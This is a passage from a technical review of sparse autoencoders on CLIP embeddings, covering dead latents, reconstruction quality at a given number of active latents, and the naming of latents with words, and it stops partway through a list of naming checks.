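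Across 454 layers from 19 models, γ had a rank correlation with the starting death rate of 0.82 for latents with negative scores and 0.89 for those that never reached the top k. The models included several image networks but not CLIP. For embeddings of length 1, $\gamma^2 = c/(1-c)$, where c is the average cosine similarity between pairs of embeddings. A γ of 3 needs an average cosine of 0.9, and AlphaFold3's γ of about 15 would need 0.996. CLIP's image embeddings cluster in a cone, so they have some offset, but one as large as AlphaFold3's would be surprising.

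Subtracting the mean removes the offset. In experiments by Simon and colleagues, this cut the share of latents dead at the start from 98% to under 5% on AlphaFold3, and from 83% to nearly zero on the protein model ESM3. Centring also helped more than adding latents on ESM3, where a centred SAE with 2,048 latents captured 100 of 187 known biological concepts, compared with 73 for an uncentred SAE with 8,192.

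The choice of centre can also affect how many latents die. At one layer of the image network DINOv3-B, subtracting the ordinary mean raised the share of dead latents from 58% to 92%, because a few tokens with extreme values had pulled the mean away from the rest. Subtracting the geometric median instead reduced the share to zero. Zaigrajew and colleagues centre their CLIP embeddings, so a shared offset is unlikely to explain their dead latents.

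Centring does not help when nearly all the variation lies along a few directions. Latents that point along those directions then have the largest scores on almost every input, and the others never reach the top k. In Evo1, a genome model, four of 4,096 directions carry 99% of the variance. Even after centring, 73% of latents were dead at the start of training. Whitening, which rescales the data to have equal variance in every direction, brought this to zero. But it changes the training objective, since the SAE then has to reconstruct tiny variations as accurately as large ones.

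Simon and colleagues recommend whitening when the effective number of directions is below about 2% of the vector's dimensions, which would be about 15 directions for a 768-dimensional CLIP embedding. They did not measure the effective number of directions for CLIP, but one batch of embeddings is enough to check it.

### Deaths during training

Latents that start out alive can still die later, and one risk comes from their starting weights. If a latent's encoder row and decoder direction are initially unrelated, the latent adds a more or less random vector to the reconstruction when it fires. About half the time this increases the error, and training then lowers the latent's score. Starting the encoder as a copy of the decoder (tied initialisation) avoids this mismatch.

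A high learning rate can also kill latents, because one large update may push a latent's score below zero on every image. Simon and colleagues write that on artificial data, changing the learning rate alone raised the share of dead latents from near zero to over 90%, with or without centring. But the caption of the figure they cite contradicts this for centred SAEs, giving less than 6% at every learning rate tested. The learning rate could still matter for CLIP, since Zaigrajew and colleagues trained their TopK SAEs at 0.0005, ten times the rate of their L1 SAEs.

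An L1 penalty that is too strong has a similar effect. Simon and colleagues trained a centred L1 SAE on a layer of the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5. None of its latents were dead at the start, but with λ = 0.1 about 80% of them died during training.

The optimiser can also cause latents to die. Adam, the usual choice, scales each update using running averages of past gradients. If a latent hasn't fired for a long time, these averages are out of date, and its next firing can lead to an oversized update that makes it inactive again. Simon and colleagues cite earlier work in which SparseAdam, a version of Adam that updates the averages only for latents with a nonzero gradient, substantially reduced this kind of death.

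### Rare features and the number of images

Some latents may die because the training images contain too few examples of what they could represent. Daujotas's later SAE had 60,620 live latents and an L0 of about 60, so its 5 million training images produced about 300 million firings. That is an average of about 4,950 per live latent, which seems like plenty.

However, the average is a poor guide to rare features. A feature present in 1 image in 100,000 appears about 50 times in 5 million images, and only 14 times in the 1.4 million that Daujotas used for the first SAE. Training for more epochs repeats the same 14 pictures. In batches of 4,096, one of these pictures appears about once every 24 batches. In between, the other latents keep changing, and they may learn to reconstruct the rare feature well enough that no separate latent ever learns to represent it.

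*Interpreting and Steering Features in Images* attributes the 105,000 dead latents in the first SAE (64% of the total) to insufficient data for such a large dictionary. In the later SAE, only about 26% of the 81,920 latents were dead. This drop seems to support the explanation, but the dictionary size and the number and variety of images all changed between the two runs, so we can't tell which changes caused it.

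The number of live latents rose only slightly, from about 58,000 to 60,620. Perhaps shrinking the dictionary mainly removed latents that would have died anyway. But nobody trained a dictionary of 163,840 on the larger dataset, and it might have kept far more than 60,000 latents alive.

### Dead latents at three dictionary sizes

Zaigrajew and colleagues' comparison is more controlled because they trained every SAE on the same images and varied the dictionary size and sparsity rule separately. The table gives their counts of dead latents on the training set for ViT-L/14.

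| Sparsity method | 6,144 latents (8×) | 12,288 latents (16×) | 24,576 latents (32×) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, k = 64 | 335 (5%) | 2,079 (17%) | 9,347 (38%) |
| TopK, k = 128 | 117 (2%) | 897 (7%) | 5,604 (23%) |
| TopK, k = 256 | 296 (5%) | 1,383 (11%) | 6,590 (27%) |
| L1, λ = 0.001, 0.003 or 0.03 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Matryoshka, reverse weights | 4 (0.1%) | 124 (1%) | 142 (0.6%) |
| Matryoshka, uniform weights | 22 (0.4%) | 491 (4%) | 162 (0.7%) |

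In all three TopK rows, the share of dead latents rises with every doubling of the dictionary, but the number of live latents rises too. At k = 64, the live count goes from 5,809 to 10,209 and then 15,229.

The last doubling may partly reflect the shorter training of the 32× SAEs, which gave outranked latents less time to revive. For the largest SAE with k = 64, the paper lists 9,347 dead latents with the image results but 2,079 with the text results. The 2,079 is probably a copying error, because it matches the count for the 16× SAE, and because 9,347 is 38% of the latents, close to the 34% that the same setting gave on ViT-B/16.

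Competition between latents explains much of the difference in how many die under each method. TopK gives a gradient only to the latents it selects, so those that are outranked can't learn. L1 gives one to every latent with a positive score, even if others score higher. This Matryoshka design does too, because its largest budget covers the whole dictionary.

The counts on ImageNet support this explanation. In the largest SAE with k = 64, all 9,347 dead latents fire on at least one ImageNet picture, although they never fired on three million training images. This is probably because Zaigrajew and colleagues switched off the TopK rule for the ImageNet test. With 6,144 latents and k = 64, for example, the reported sparsity on ImageNet implies about 307 active latents per image, rather than at most 64. If TopK was off, the dead latents have positive scores on some images and are dead only because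 TopK never selects them.

L1 and Matryoshka SAEs avoid dead latents partly because they are much less sparse. With 6,144 latents, the strictest L1 SAE has about 490 active per ImageNet image and the reverse-weighted Matryoshka SAE has about 1,050, while the TopK SAEs were trained with 64 to 256 active latents. An L1 SAE that averaged 64 active latents per image might well have dead latents too.

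Competition alone doesn't explain the row for k = 256. It has more dead latents than k = 128 at all three dictionary sizes, although having more places available should mean that fewer latents die. On ViT-B/16 with k = 256, the number of dead latents rises from 8 of 4,096 to 4,686 of 8,192 and then to 10,480 of 16,384. The first doubling of the dictionary reduced the number of live latents from 4,088 to 3,506.

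One possible reason is the learning rate, which Zaigrajew and colleagues tuned on the smallest ViT-L/14 dictionary and reused everywhere else. Another is that 256 latents can reconstruct a 512-number embedding so well that little error remains for the others to reduce. The paper gives one count per setting, so we don't know how much the counts would vary between runs. The pattern is not universal, since *Explanations that Transfer*, introduced below, reports fewer dead latents at each higher k.

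### A large dictionary with few dead latents

A large TopK dictionary can have few dead latents. *Prisma* (2025), which describes an open-source toolkit for studying vision models, includes SAEs trained on the class token at inner layers of a CLIP ViT-B/32. They have 49,152 latents, 64 times the length of the class token, and use k = 64. The *CLIP Sparse Autoencoder Checkpoint* for layer 11 lists no dead latents after 110 million training samples, and the one for layer 9 lists none after 123 million.

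The difference in the amount of training is smaller than it looks, so it may not be the explanation. The 110 million figure is exactly 26,899 batches of 4,096, so it evidently includes repeat passes over the same images. By the same measure, the 32× SAEs of Zaigrajew and colleagues were trained on about 60 million samples. With k = 64, each latent fires on average about 156,000 times in the 32× SAE and 143,000 times in the layer 11 SAE, counting dead latents. The *Prisma* SAEs also use a lower learning rate (0.0002) and a different input, either of which might help.

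Even the count of zero dead latents is uncertain. *Prisma* itself reports that 97.99% of latents are alive at layer 11 and 98.90% at layer 9, which would leave about 990 and 540 dead. The two sources may have used different images or thresholds.

The share of latents that die clearly depends on the input. At layer 1, with the same k and dictionary size, *Prisma* reports only 4.86% of latents alive. CLIP's class token starts as the same vector for every image, and after so few layers it probably still varies little between images. Simon and colleagues would expect many latents to die on this kind of input, where the vectors have a large shared part and little variation.

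### Which remedies work on CLIP?

Resampling gives a dead latent new weights, usually pointed towards inputs that the SAE reconstructs badly. It isn't clear how much Rao and colleagues needed resampling for their L1 SAEs, since Zaigrajew and colleagues trained L1 SAEs without it and had no dead latents.

Simon and colleagues found that **ghost gradients**, the extra training signal that Fry used, helped on some models but did not fix deaths caused by a shared offset. They suspect the signal is too weak when a latent's score is far below zero, because it shrinks exponentially as the score falls.

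**The auxiliary loss (AuxK)** gives dead latents a separate task, which is to reconstruct what the live latents missed. It adds a term of the form

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}} = \frac{1}{32}\,\big\|(x - \hat{x}) - W_{\text{dec}}\,z_{\text{dead}}\big\|^2$$

where $z_{\text{dead}}$ holds the activations that the highest-scoring dead latents would have if TopK did not exclude them. The weight of 1/32 is the one that Simon and colleagues used. The activations still pass through ReLU, so a latent with a negative score gets no help. AuxK did little for the models with the largest offsets, where most of the dead latents were of this kind.

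The auxiliary loss worked much better on text embeddings in *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), a study of medical search. An SAE with 9,216 latents and k = 64, trained on embeddings from Google's Gemini, averaged 2,713 dead latents over three runs without the loss and 38 with it. At k = 128, the number fell from 1,296 to 184. Zaigrajew and colleagues didn't try the auxiliary loss, but it should be able to revive their dead latents too, since these are probably outranked by other latents rather than stuck below zero.

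Tied initialisation takes little compute and may reduce the number of dead latents, but it isn't enough by itself. A commenter on Daujotas's post recommended combining it with TopK. Zaigrajew and colleagues used this combination on CLIP and still had 38% dead latents in their largest dictionary at k = 64.

Zaigrajew and colleagues used **soft-capping**, which limits activations with a tanh function, in some Matryoshka SAEs. A latent near the cap can no longer reconstruct a large component on its own, which may leave more of the reconstruction to other latents. With 12,288 latents, soft-capping reduced the number dead on the training set from 124 to 66 with reverse weights and from 491 to 172 with uniform weights. With 6,144 latents, the number fell from 4 to 2 and from 22 to 3, respectively.

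The benefit is less clear on ImageNet, where soft-capping increased the number of dead latents from 22 to 87 with uniform weights and 12,288 latents. It also slightly raised the reconstruction error in all four comparisons. Because Matryoshka SAEs already have few dead latents, we can't tell from these results whether soft-capping would solve the dead-latent problem in a TopK SAE.

**More or different data** may help with rare features. Daujotas's two runs are consistent with this, but they differed in too many ways to test it. The 6,144-latent Matryoshka SAEs that Zaigrajew and colleagues trained on images had only 4 and 22 dead latents, and those trained on captions had none.

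### What a dead count hides

A latent that fires on 1 image in 100,000 has a 37% chance of staying silent over 100,000 test images, but almost no chance over 5 million. Simon and colleagues found that death rates on their models levelled off at around 100,000 test inputs, so they used that many for their final counts. During training, they counted a latent as dead if it had not fired in 256,000 inputs.

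The number of dead latents depends on the kind of images used as well as how many there are. Zaigrajew and colleagues' largest uniform-weighted Matryoshka SAE has 162 dead latents on its training images, 297 on ImageNet and 126 on a set of captions.

A latent that almost never fires can also avoid being counted as dead. In *SynthSAEBench* (2026), which tests SAEs on artificial data, BatchTopK SAEs and especially Matryoshka SAEs had more dead latents at an L0 of 15, even with an auxiliary loss. But these latents still fired occasionally, at intervals much longer than the window used to count a latent as dead.

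*Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper* describes a more extreme case, a language-model SAE that had no dead latents but in which more than half the latents fired on fewer than 1 in 10,000 inputs. These latents had nearly identical encoder weights, and 95% of them fired together on one input. An SAE with no dead latents can therefore still waste half its dictionary, so a histogram of firing rates is more informative than a count of dead latents.

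The layer 11 SAE from *Prisma* looks much better by this measure. Only 10 of its 49,152 latents fire on fewer than 1 in 100,000 samples. The geometric mean of its latents' firing rates is about 1 in 2,560 samples, compared with 1 in 768 if all of them fired equally often.

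## How much of the embedding is recovered at a given number of active latents?

An SAE with about 60 active latents per image recovered 65% of the variance in CLIP's final embeddings, and one with about 1,050 recovered more than 99%. The higher figure is less impressive because that SAE used more active latents than the embedding has dimensions (768). The two results are also hard to compare because they come from different encoders and different images. Other published SAEs are just as hard to compare, since papers count active latents in different ways or omit the count.

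### Explained variance without L0

Without pressure towards sparsity, an SAE can explain 100% of the variance by copying its input, as the dictionary with two latents per coordinate does. A stronger L1 penalty or a smaller k raises the reconstruction error. Every trained SAE is therefore one point on a curve of explained variance against L0, and we can't tell from explained variance alone where on the curve it lies.

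Daujotas's first post, from June 2024, reported that the SAE explained 88% of the variance in ImageNet embeddings, but gave no L0. A commenter who had trained SAEs on language models objected that the figure only makes sense for a given sparsity. The commenter wrote that if the sparsity term were set to zero, explained variance would be nearly perfect, but the SAE would be close to an identity function and its features would be meaningless.

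The commenter also described choosing L0 informally by training SAEs at several values, sampling 30 features and checking whether each kept the same meaning across its activations. For language models with vectors of 512 numbers, 20 to 100 active latents had worked well. Like the commenter, we don't know whether this range carries over to images or to CLIP's longer vectors.

Daujotas replied that investigating different values of L0 seemed especially promising. The later post reports one value, about 60 active latents per image on LAION-2B, at which the autoencoder explains 65% of the variance.

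Daujotas thought the explained variance probably dropped from 88% to 65% because the LAION images were more varied and harder to compress. This may be part of the reason, but more varied images also increase the total variance, which is the denominator of the FVU, so the FVU would have fallen if the squared error had stayed the same. Instead it rose from 0.12 to 0.35, which means the error roughly tripled relative to the variance. A much stricter limit on the number of active latents could easily cause that, but the first post gives no L0 to compare with.

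### The SAE with more than 10,000 active latents

The missing L0 is probably above 10,000, based on a measurement from two years later. In *Sparse CLIP*, Qin, Venhoff and colleagues (2026) trained a version of CLIP whose own output is sparse and compared it with publicly released SAEs, including one by Daujotas. They had enough computer memory to store up to 10,000 active latents per image, and Daujotas's SAE exceeded this limit, so they could only list its L0 as "> 10k" on both ImageNet and a set of 800,000 web images.

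They don't name the release they tested, but it was probably the June 2024 SAE, with 163,840 latents:

- The June post is the only one by Daujotas that they cite.
- The later SAE has a reported L0 of about 60, which is less than a hundredth of what they measured.
- They found that about 41% of the latents were active on at least two images. Daujotas found 35% of latents alive in the June SAE and 74% in the later one.

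The match with 35% isn't exact. Daujotas counted a latent as alive if it fired on any image, so the stricter count by Qin and colleagues should have been lower, but it was higher. Qin and colleagues may have prepared the images differently.

Another possible explanation is that they tested the later SAE with embeddings on the wrong scale. If embeddings are too long, more scores pass their thresholds and L0 rises. But this should also have made more than 74% of the latents active somewhere in the dataset, and they found only 41%.

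If it was the June SAE, the 88% of variance explained is not evidence of a sparse code. The embedding has 1,280 numbers, so copying its coordinates would take at most 1,280 active latents and explain all of the variance. The SAE used at least eight times as many and explained less. Its sparsity could still have looked respectable as a percentage, since 10,000 active latents are only 6% of 163,840.

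L0 counts a barely active latent the same as a strongly active one, so all 10,000 latents do not necessarily matter for every image. Suppose an embedding uses 60 random directions with strength 1 and another 10,000 with strength 0.01. Its L0 is 10,060, but the 60 strong directions contribute about 60 units of squared length and the 10,000 weak ones contribute about 1. Removing all the weak ones would reduce the squared length by less than 2%.

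The June SAE could have a sparse core of this kind. That would fit Daujotas's observation that changing one strongly active feature worked well even when many others seemed to encode a similar concept. One could test this directly by keeping the 60 largest activations for each image, setting the rest to zero and recomputing the explained variance. The result could be compared with the later SAE's explained variance at the same L0, although the images would still differ.

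### From shares of zeros to counts

Zaigrajew and colleagues summarise their Matryoshka results as a cosine similarity of 0.99 and an FVU below 0.1 at about 80% sparsity. In a dictionary of 6,144 latents, 80% sparsity leaves about 1,230 of them active. The shares of zeros in their results tables convert to counts in the same way:

$$\text{active latents} = m \times (1 - \text{share of zeros})$$

For the reverse-weighted Matryoshka SAEs on ViT-L/14, tested on ImageNet, this gives:

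| Latents | Share of zeros | Active latents per image | Active latents ÷ 768 | FVU | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6,144 (8×) | 0.829 | about 1,050 | 1.4 | 0.007 | 99.3% |
| 12,288 (16×) | 0.884 | about 1,425 | 1.9 | 0.005 | 99.5% |
| 24,576 (32×) | 0.927 | about 1,794 | 2.3 | 0.003 | 99.7% |

The largest dictionary has the most active latents but looks the sparsest by share of zeros, because dictionary size grows faster than the number of active latents. Dead latents inflate the share in the same way. Adding 6,144 dead latents to the smallest SAE would raise its share of zeros from 0.829 to about 0.915 without changing its reconstructions.

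The table also doesn't show that larger dictionaries reconstruct better at a given sparsity. The FVU falls from 0.007 to 0.003, but each image uses about 70% more latents, which should lower the error for an SAE of any size. To separate the two effects, we would need the FVU of all three SAEs at the same number of active latents.

All three counts are above 768, the number of coordinates in the embedding. A code with 1,050 active latents may still be easier to read than the raw coordinates, because the Matryoshka loss also trains the 64 largest activations to reconstruct the embedding on their own. But the FVU of 0.007 is for all the active latents, so we can't infer from it how much the largest 64 recover.

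The TopK results have a different problem. Zaigrajew and colleagues probably switched off the TopK rule for the ImageNet test. That would explain why they report that 0.950 of the latents are zero for the SAE with k = 64 and 6,144 latents, which leaves about 307 active, when the rule would require at least 0.990 to be zero.

Turning the rule off could also make the error higher than with only the top 64 latents, even though more latents are active. The SAE was trained to reconstruct each embedding from 64 latents. With the rule off, about 243 others add their directions too, which the SAE was never trained to include. In the earlier (3, 5) example, adding up all the overlapping directions gave a reconstruction about twice as large as it should be.

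An FVU measured this way doesn't belong at either 64 or 307 active latents on a fair TopK curve, because an SAE trained to use 307 would probably do better. Several printed values for k = 64 are also identical at 12,288 and 24,576 latents. This suggests another copying error, so we can't use those values to tell how TopK results change with dictionary size.

The same uncertainty affects an SAE from the *Prisma* toolkit, trained on the class token at layer 11 of ViT-B/32. Qin and colleagues measured 916 active latents per image on ImageNet and 1,008 on their web images. The layer 11 TopK SAE described earlier has k = 64, so they must have tested either a different SAE from the toolkit or the same one without its TopK rule. Elsewhere they give its sparsity as 2.8%. If it has 49,152 latents, about 1,376 would be active, which matches neither measurement.

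L0 also depends on the test images. Qin and colleagues trained a sparse version of CLIP with 55,296 outputs, and on average 469 of them are active for an ImageNet image and 386 for a web image. For a second version, the averages are 344 and 281. Both versions activate about a fifth more outputs on ImageNet, so a difference of this size between two papers may come from the images alone.

### Comparing methods at the same L0

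To find out which type of SAE is best, we have to compare explained variance at the same L0. Papadimitriou and colleagues did this for five dictionary-learning methods on CLIP and three similar models, plotting each method's R² on their 600,000 COCO embeddings against the number of active latents.

TopK, JumpReLU and BatchTopK gave the best balance between sparsity and reconstruction on all four models, with BatchTopK slightly ahead. The comparison also included semi-nonnegative matrix factorisation (Semi-NMF), which reconstructed the embeddings less accurately than the SAEs at a given sparsity. Like an SAE, Semi-NMF represents each embedding as a sum of dictionary directions with activations that can't be negative, but it fits the activations directly to the data instead of computing them with an encoder.

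These R² scores are not comparable with those of an SAE trained only on images, because the COCO embeddings include captions as well as photographs. The modality gap between the two groups adds to the total variance. Suppose a dataset is half images and half captions, the group means are 0.8 apart, and the variance within each group is 0.5. Each mean is then 0.4 from the overall mean, which adds 0.4² = 0.16 to the variance, for a total of 0.66. A single latent that fires on every image and no caption could explain the extra 0.16, or 24% of the total.

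An R² of 0.80 on this mixed dataset leaves an unexplained variance of 0.132. If the error is the same for images and captions, that is 26% of the variance within each group, so the SAE would explain 74% of the variance among photographs, not 80%. These numbers are illustrative, but the effect is realistic. Dhimoïla and colleagues found a few strongly used latents in their SAEs that act as a constant offset for one kind of input.

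Explained variance is also a poor guide to whether an SAE has learned rare features, because it is an average over inputs. In an SAE with 4,096 latents that Papadimitriou and colleagues trained on SigLIP2, 512 latents account for about 99% of the total activation and the other 3,584 for the remaining 1%. Deleting those 3,584 would probably change R² very little, even though it could ruin the reconstruction of the few inputs that depend on one of them.

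Reconstruction quality is also a poor guide to whether an SAE has learned the right directions, as Dhimoïla and colleagues showed with artificial data. They generated pairs of vectors, one standing for an image and one for its caption, from 20 active directions each. They had chosen the directions themselves, so they could check which ones an SAE recovered. They trained one SAE in the ordinary way and another with their extra alignment term.

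Both SAEs had an R² of at least 0.99. But when the true shared directions were identical for images and captions, the ordinary SAE scored 0.29 and the SAE with the extra term scored 0.52 on how well their latents' firing patterns matched the true ones (higher is better). The directions of the SAE with the extra term were also closer to the true ones, at a distance of 0.18 compared with 0.40 for the ordinary SAE.

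When the true directions differed between images and captions, both SAEs scored about 0.82, so the extra term helped only when the data had the structure it was designed for. Real embeddings have no known true directions to check against, and an R² of 0.99 would look equally good in all of these cases.

### What does the missing part contain?

At an FVU of 0.172, the reconstructions miss 17% of the variance, but the share of what CLIP recognises that is lost may be different. To measure the practical effect, Zaigrajew and colleagues compared a linear probe's predictions on the original embeddings with its predictions on the reconstructions. A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts a label from a weighted sum of an embedding's coordinates. The predictions agreed for 93.0% of images at an FVU of 0.172 and for 99.5% at an FVU of 0.002.

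So losing 17% of the variance changed only 7% of the predictions. Most of the lost variance evidently lies in directions the classifier doesn't depend on, or is too small to change the predicted class.

Between the two results, the FVU falls by a factor of 86, but the share of changed predictions falls only by a factor of 14, from 70 in 1,000 to 5 in 1,000. This is partly because the FVU depends on the squared length of the residual, while a linear classifier's scores change in proportion to the length itself. An 86-fold drop in squared error shortens the typical residual by a factor of about 9, which is closer to 14.

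An agreement of 93% means that accuracy changed by at most 7 percentage points. The change may be smaller, because some of the changed predictions may already have been wrong, and the reconstruction may have corrected some.

Cosine similarity, which Zaigrajew and colleagues also report, often makes a reconstruction look better than FVU does. For centred embeddings, if the residual is perpendicular to the reconstruction, the two are related by

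$$\cos(x, \hat{x}) = \sqrt{1 - \mathrm{FVU}}$$

for an embedding with a typical share of error. An FVU of 0.172 then gives a cosine of 0.91. If we add the dataset's mean back to both vectors before comparing them, the cosine rises further because they share that part exactly. With a mean that holds half of the embeddings' squared length, the same reconstructions would have a cosine of about 0.96.

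Even a cosine of 0.95 between an embedding and its reconstruction can be too low for image search. Two vectors of length 1 with this cosine are about 0.32 apart, and a search may confuse photographs whose embeddings are closer together than that. At 0.99, the distance is still 0.14. Zaigrajew and colleagues also measure whether images keep the same nearest neighbours after reconstruction, which is more relevant to search than the average cosine.

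Replacing CLIP's activations with SAE reconstructions can reduce its accuracy more on some kinds of image than on others. Qin and colleagues replaced the network's class tokens with reconstructions from the layer 11 SAE from *Prisma*, then tested how well CLIP could still match pictures to class names without further training. This SAE works on an inner layer, so the numbers don't apply directly to final embeddings.

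| Test | Accuracy with original embeddings | Accuracy with reconstructions | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 68.8% | 67.5% | 1.3 |
| Cat and dog breeds | 89.6% | 89.1% | 0.5 |
| Food | 85.5% | 84.5% | 1.0 |
| Cars | 86.1% | 85.0% | 1.1 |
| Aircraft | 24.6% | 22.9% | 1.7 |
| Scenes | 67.8% | 66.0% | 1.8 |
| Flowers | 73.3% | 69.5% | 3.8 |

The SAE's training images all came from ImageNet, which has many classes of dog but hardly any of flowers. This may be why accuracy falls almost eight times as much on flower species as on cat and dog breeds. It doesn't explain every result, since ImageNet doesn't distinguish makes of car either, and accuracy on cars falls by only 1.1 points. Testing this SAE only on ImageNet would have missed its largest loss in accuracy.

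A second subject in the picture may also be lost when few latents are active. The evidence comes from the two sparse versions of CLIP that Qin and colleagues trained, which have no decoder and therefore no FVU. They had about 365 and 260 active outputs per image (converted from the reported percentages). Averaged over six general classification tests, they did at least as well as an ordinary CLIP trained for comparison.

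The sparse models did worse at matching COCO photographs with captions. The ordinary model ranked the right photograph first for 45.5% of captions, the version with 365 active outputs for 43.7%, and the one with 260 for 41.8%. COCO captions often describe several things, and Qin and colleagues suspect that the sparse models concentrate on the main subject of each picture. They didn't test this directly, and the sparser model also had a lower limit on CLIP's temperature setting, which could also have affected retrieval. If their explanation is right, an SAE with few active latents might have the same weakness, and classifying each picture with a single label probably wouldn't reveal it.

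Classification accuracy also doesn't measure how a picture looks. Images that Daujotas generated from the June SAE's reconstructions lost some aesthetic information and were of lower quality, so the missing 12% of the variance visibly affected the images. Daujotas therefore added the residual back when editing.

However, some variance can be lost without harm. Dhimoïla and colleagues removed the latents that fire only on images or only on text, which closed the gap between image and text vectors, and performance did not suffer. An SAE that uses many latents to reconstruct this gap will have a higher explained variance on mixed data without being more useful for matching pictures to captions.

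### What a comparable result has to include

A result can be compared with others only if it states the following:

- **L0 as a count**, measured in the same test as the explained variance. The count should say whether a TopK rule was on and how large an activation had to be to count as active. Ideally, there would be several points, such as 16, 32, 64, 128 and 256 active latents, so that readers can compare SAEs at the same L0.
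- **The dataset**, including whether it contained captions and whether the SAE had already seen the images in training. An SAE trained on ImageNet should also be tested on other pictures, given how much worse the *Prisma* SAE did on flowers.
- **Centring and scaling.** Explained variance has to be relative to the mean of the test embeddings, with separate means for images and text if both are present. Cosine similarities need a note on whether the mean was included.
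- **Dead latents** on the same images, so that readers know how many latents were available to produce the reconstruction.

Daujotas's later post comes close, since it gives the L0, the explained variance, the dataset and the share of dead latents. It doesn't state how the embeddings were centred or whether the test images were new to the SAE, and it gives only one point on the curve. For ViT-L/14, the most useful addition would be a comparison of explained variance between the Matryoshka SAEs, with only their 64 largest activations kept, and a TopK SAE tested with its k = 64 rule applied.

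## Can features learned from images be named with words, and do they work on text?

CLIP embeds images and text in the same space, so we can name a latent by finding the word whose text embedding lies closest to the latent's decoder direction. Rao and colleagues proposed this method, which needs neither labelled images nor a language model to write descriptions. The names are often good, but the method returns a word for every latent, even one that has no clear meaning. A latent named this way may not fire on captions, since most latents fire on only one kind of input, even in SAEs trained on both images and captions.

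### The closest word

Rao and colleagues took the 20,000 most frequent English words, ran each one through CLIP's text network and compared the results with every decoder direction. The name of latent j is

$$s_j = \underset{v \in V}{\arg\max}\; \cos\big(d_j,\, T(v)\big)$$

where V is the vocabulary and T(v) is the text embedding of the word v. (The published formula has "arg min", which would pick the least similar word, but the surrounding text makes clear that they meant the closest.)

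The naming method uses the decoder direction $d_j$ because the SAE has no $b_{\text{pre}}$, so if latent j is the only active one, the reconstruction is a multiple of $d_j$. We can think of $d_j$ as the embedding of an imaginary picture that contains only this feature. CLIP's training gives pictures a high cosine similarity with their captions, so the right word for the feature should have a high cosine similarity with $d_j$.

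A single word can still miss part of a feature. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the direction for "dogs on grass" was (0.6, 0.8). If the words "dog" and "grass" lie at (1, 0) and (0, 1), their similarities to that direction are 0.6 and 0.8, so the latent gets the name "grass", which leaves out the dog.

### How accurate are the names?

Rao and colleagues ran a small user study on latents from their ResNet-50 SAE. They sorted all 8,192 by each latent's similarity to its assigned word and drew five at random from each of the top 2,000, the middle 4,192 and the bottom 2,000. For each latent drawn, the 22 participants, recruited internally, saw the assigned word and the 12 images that activated the latent most, taken from three datasets. They rated from 1 to 5 whether the images had a recognisable concept in common and whether the word described it.

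For comparison, the survey included nine coordinates of the raw embedding, named with an older method, CLIP-Dissect. The SAE latents generally did better on both questions. Latents less similar to their assigned word were less consistent, and the group with the lowest similarity, which represents about a quarter of the dictionary, did poorly. Similarity is therefore a rough guide to whether a name can be trusted. But the survey covered only 15 latents, and seeing the word next to the images may have helped people find a common theme.

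A second test used SUNAttributes, a dataset of scene photographs labelled with 102 attributes. Rao and colleagues used the attributes as the vocabulary, merged latents with the same name and compared the active ones with the labels. They scored each image by the Jaccard index, which is the number of attributes both present and predicted, divided by the number present or predicted. The SAE scored 18.3%, compared with 22.0% for matching image embeddings directly to the attribute words. Direct matching is also simpler if we already know which attributes we're looking for.

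The names were more useful in an experiment on Waterbirds-100, where every landbird in the training photographs appears on land and every waterbird on water. A classifier can therefore learn to recognise the background instead of the bird. Rao and colleagues trained a classifier that used five latents per class, then sorted the latents by whether their names referred to birds. "Sparrow", "parrot", "crow", "gull" and "ducks" counted as birds, and "forest", "clic", "landing", "beach" and "canoeing" did not.

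On the test set, where birds also appear on the wrong background, keeping only the bird latents raised accuracy from 82.8% to 89.4%, and removing them lowered it to 60.8%. The names were evidently good enough to separate birds from backgrounds, but this is a coarse distinction. The result would be the same if a latent called "sparrow" responded to any small bird.

### Classifiers built on the latents

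Rao and colleagues also trained linear classifiers for four datasets on the latent activations of a single SAE. The table compares the accuracy of these classifiers with that of linear classifiers trained on the original embeddings.

| Encoder | Classifier input | ImageNet | Places365 (scenes) | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Embedding | 73.3% | 53.4% | 88.7% | 70.3% |
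| ResNet-50 | SAE latents | 72.9% | 53.5% | 87.6% | 67.5% |
| ViT-B/16 | Embedding | 80.2% | 55.1% | 96.2% | 83.1% |
| ViT-B/16 | SAE latents | 79.5% | 55.1% | 96.0% | 82.1% |
| ViT-L/14 | Embedding | 83.9% | 55.6% | 98.0% | 87.5% |
| ViT-L/14 | SAE latents | 83.6% | 55.6% | 98.1% | 86.0% |

The largest loss is 2.8 percentage points, and there is no loss on scenes. The classifiers also beat most earlier ones that chose a new list of concepts for each task. One exception was LaBo, which reached 84.0% on ImageNet with ViT-L/14.

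These accuracies are evidence that the latents keep the information needed for classification, but not that their names are correct. The classifier uses only the activations, so shuffling the names would leave every number in the table unchanged. But it would make the explanations wrong, such as the one Rao and colleagues give for a photograph of a junkyard, where the latent that contributed most was named "corrosion".

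### When no single word fits

The simplest failure is a latent that no word describes well. One latent got the name "specified" even though its top images had no clear theme, and Rao and colleagues used it in the survey's instructions as an example of what to rate low.

In other cases, a broad word covers several narrower latents. Rao and colleagues found two latents named "bridge", one for arch bridges and one for suspension bridges. Adding "arch bridge" and "suspension bridge" to the vocabulary gave each latent the right name. Removing "bridge" instead produced the names "prague" and "lisbon". Prague has a well-known arch bridge, and Lisbon has a well-known suspension bridge, so a wrong name can still hint at what a latent responds to.

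Larger vocabularies contain near-duplicates. Zaigrajew and colleagues used a vocabulary of the most frequent single words in the captions of LAION-400M, a web dataset. It includes "blue", "blau" and "bleu", as well as "bird" and "birdie". One of their latents has the label "runnin", although its top captions are ordinary descriptions of people running.

One latent's three closest words were "hl", "hri" and "hig", with similarities of 0.45, 0.44 and 0.43. Its top captions were about a hawk, a harbour, a holiday and a hen, so it seems to respond to words beginning with h, and none of the three closest words is a good name for that.

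### Three checks on a name

To filter out weak names, Zaigrajew and colleagues first found the best latent for every word, then reversed the list to get the candidate words for each latent. They then applied three checks:

- The cosine similarity must be above 0.42.
- The best match must be at least twice as similar as the second best.
- Each latent keeps only its most similar word.

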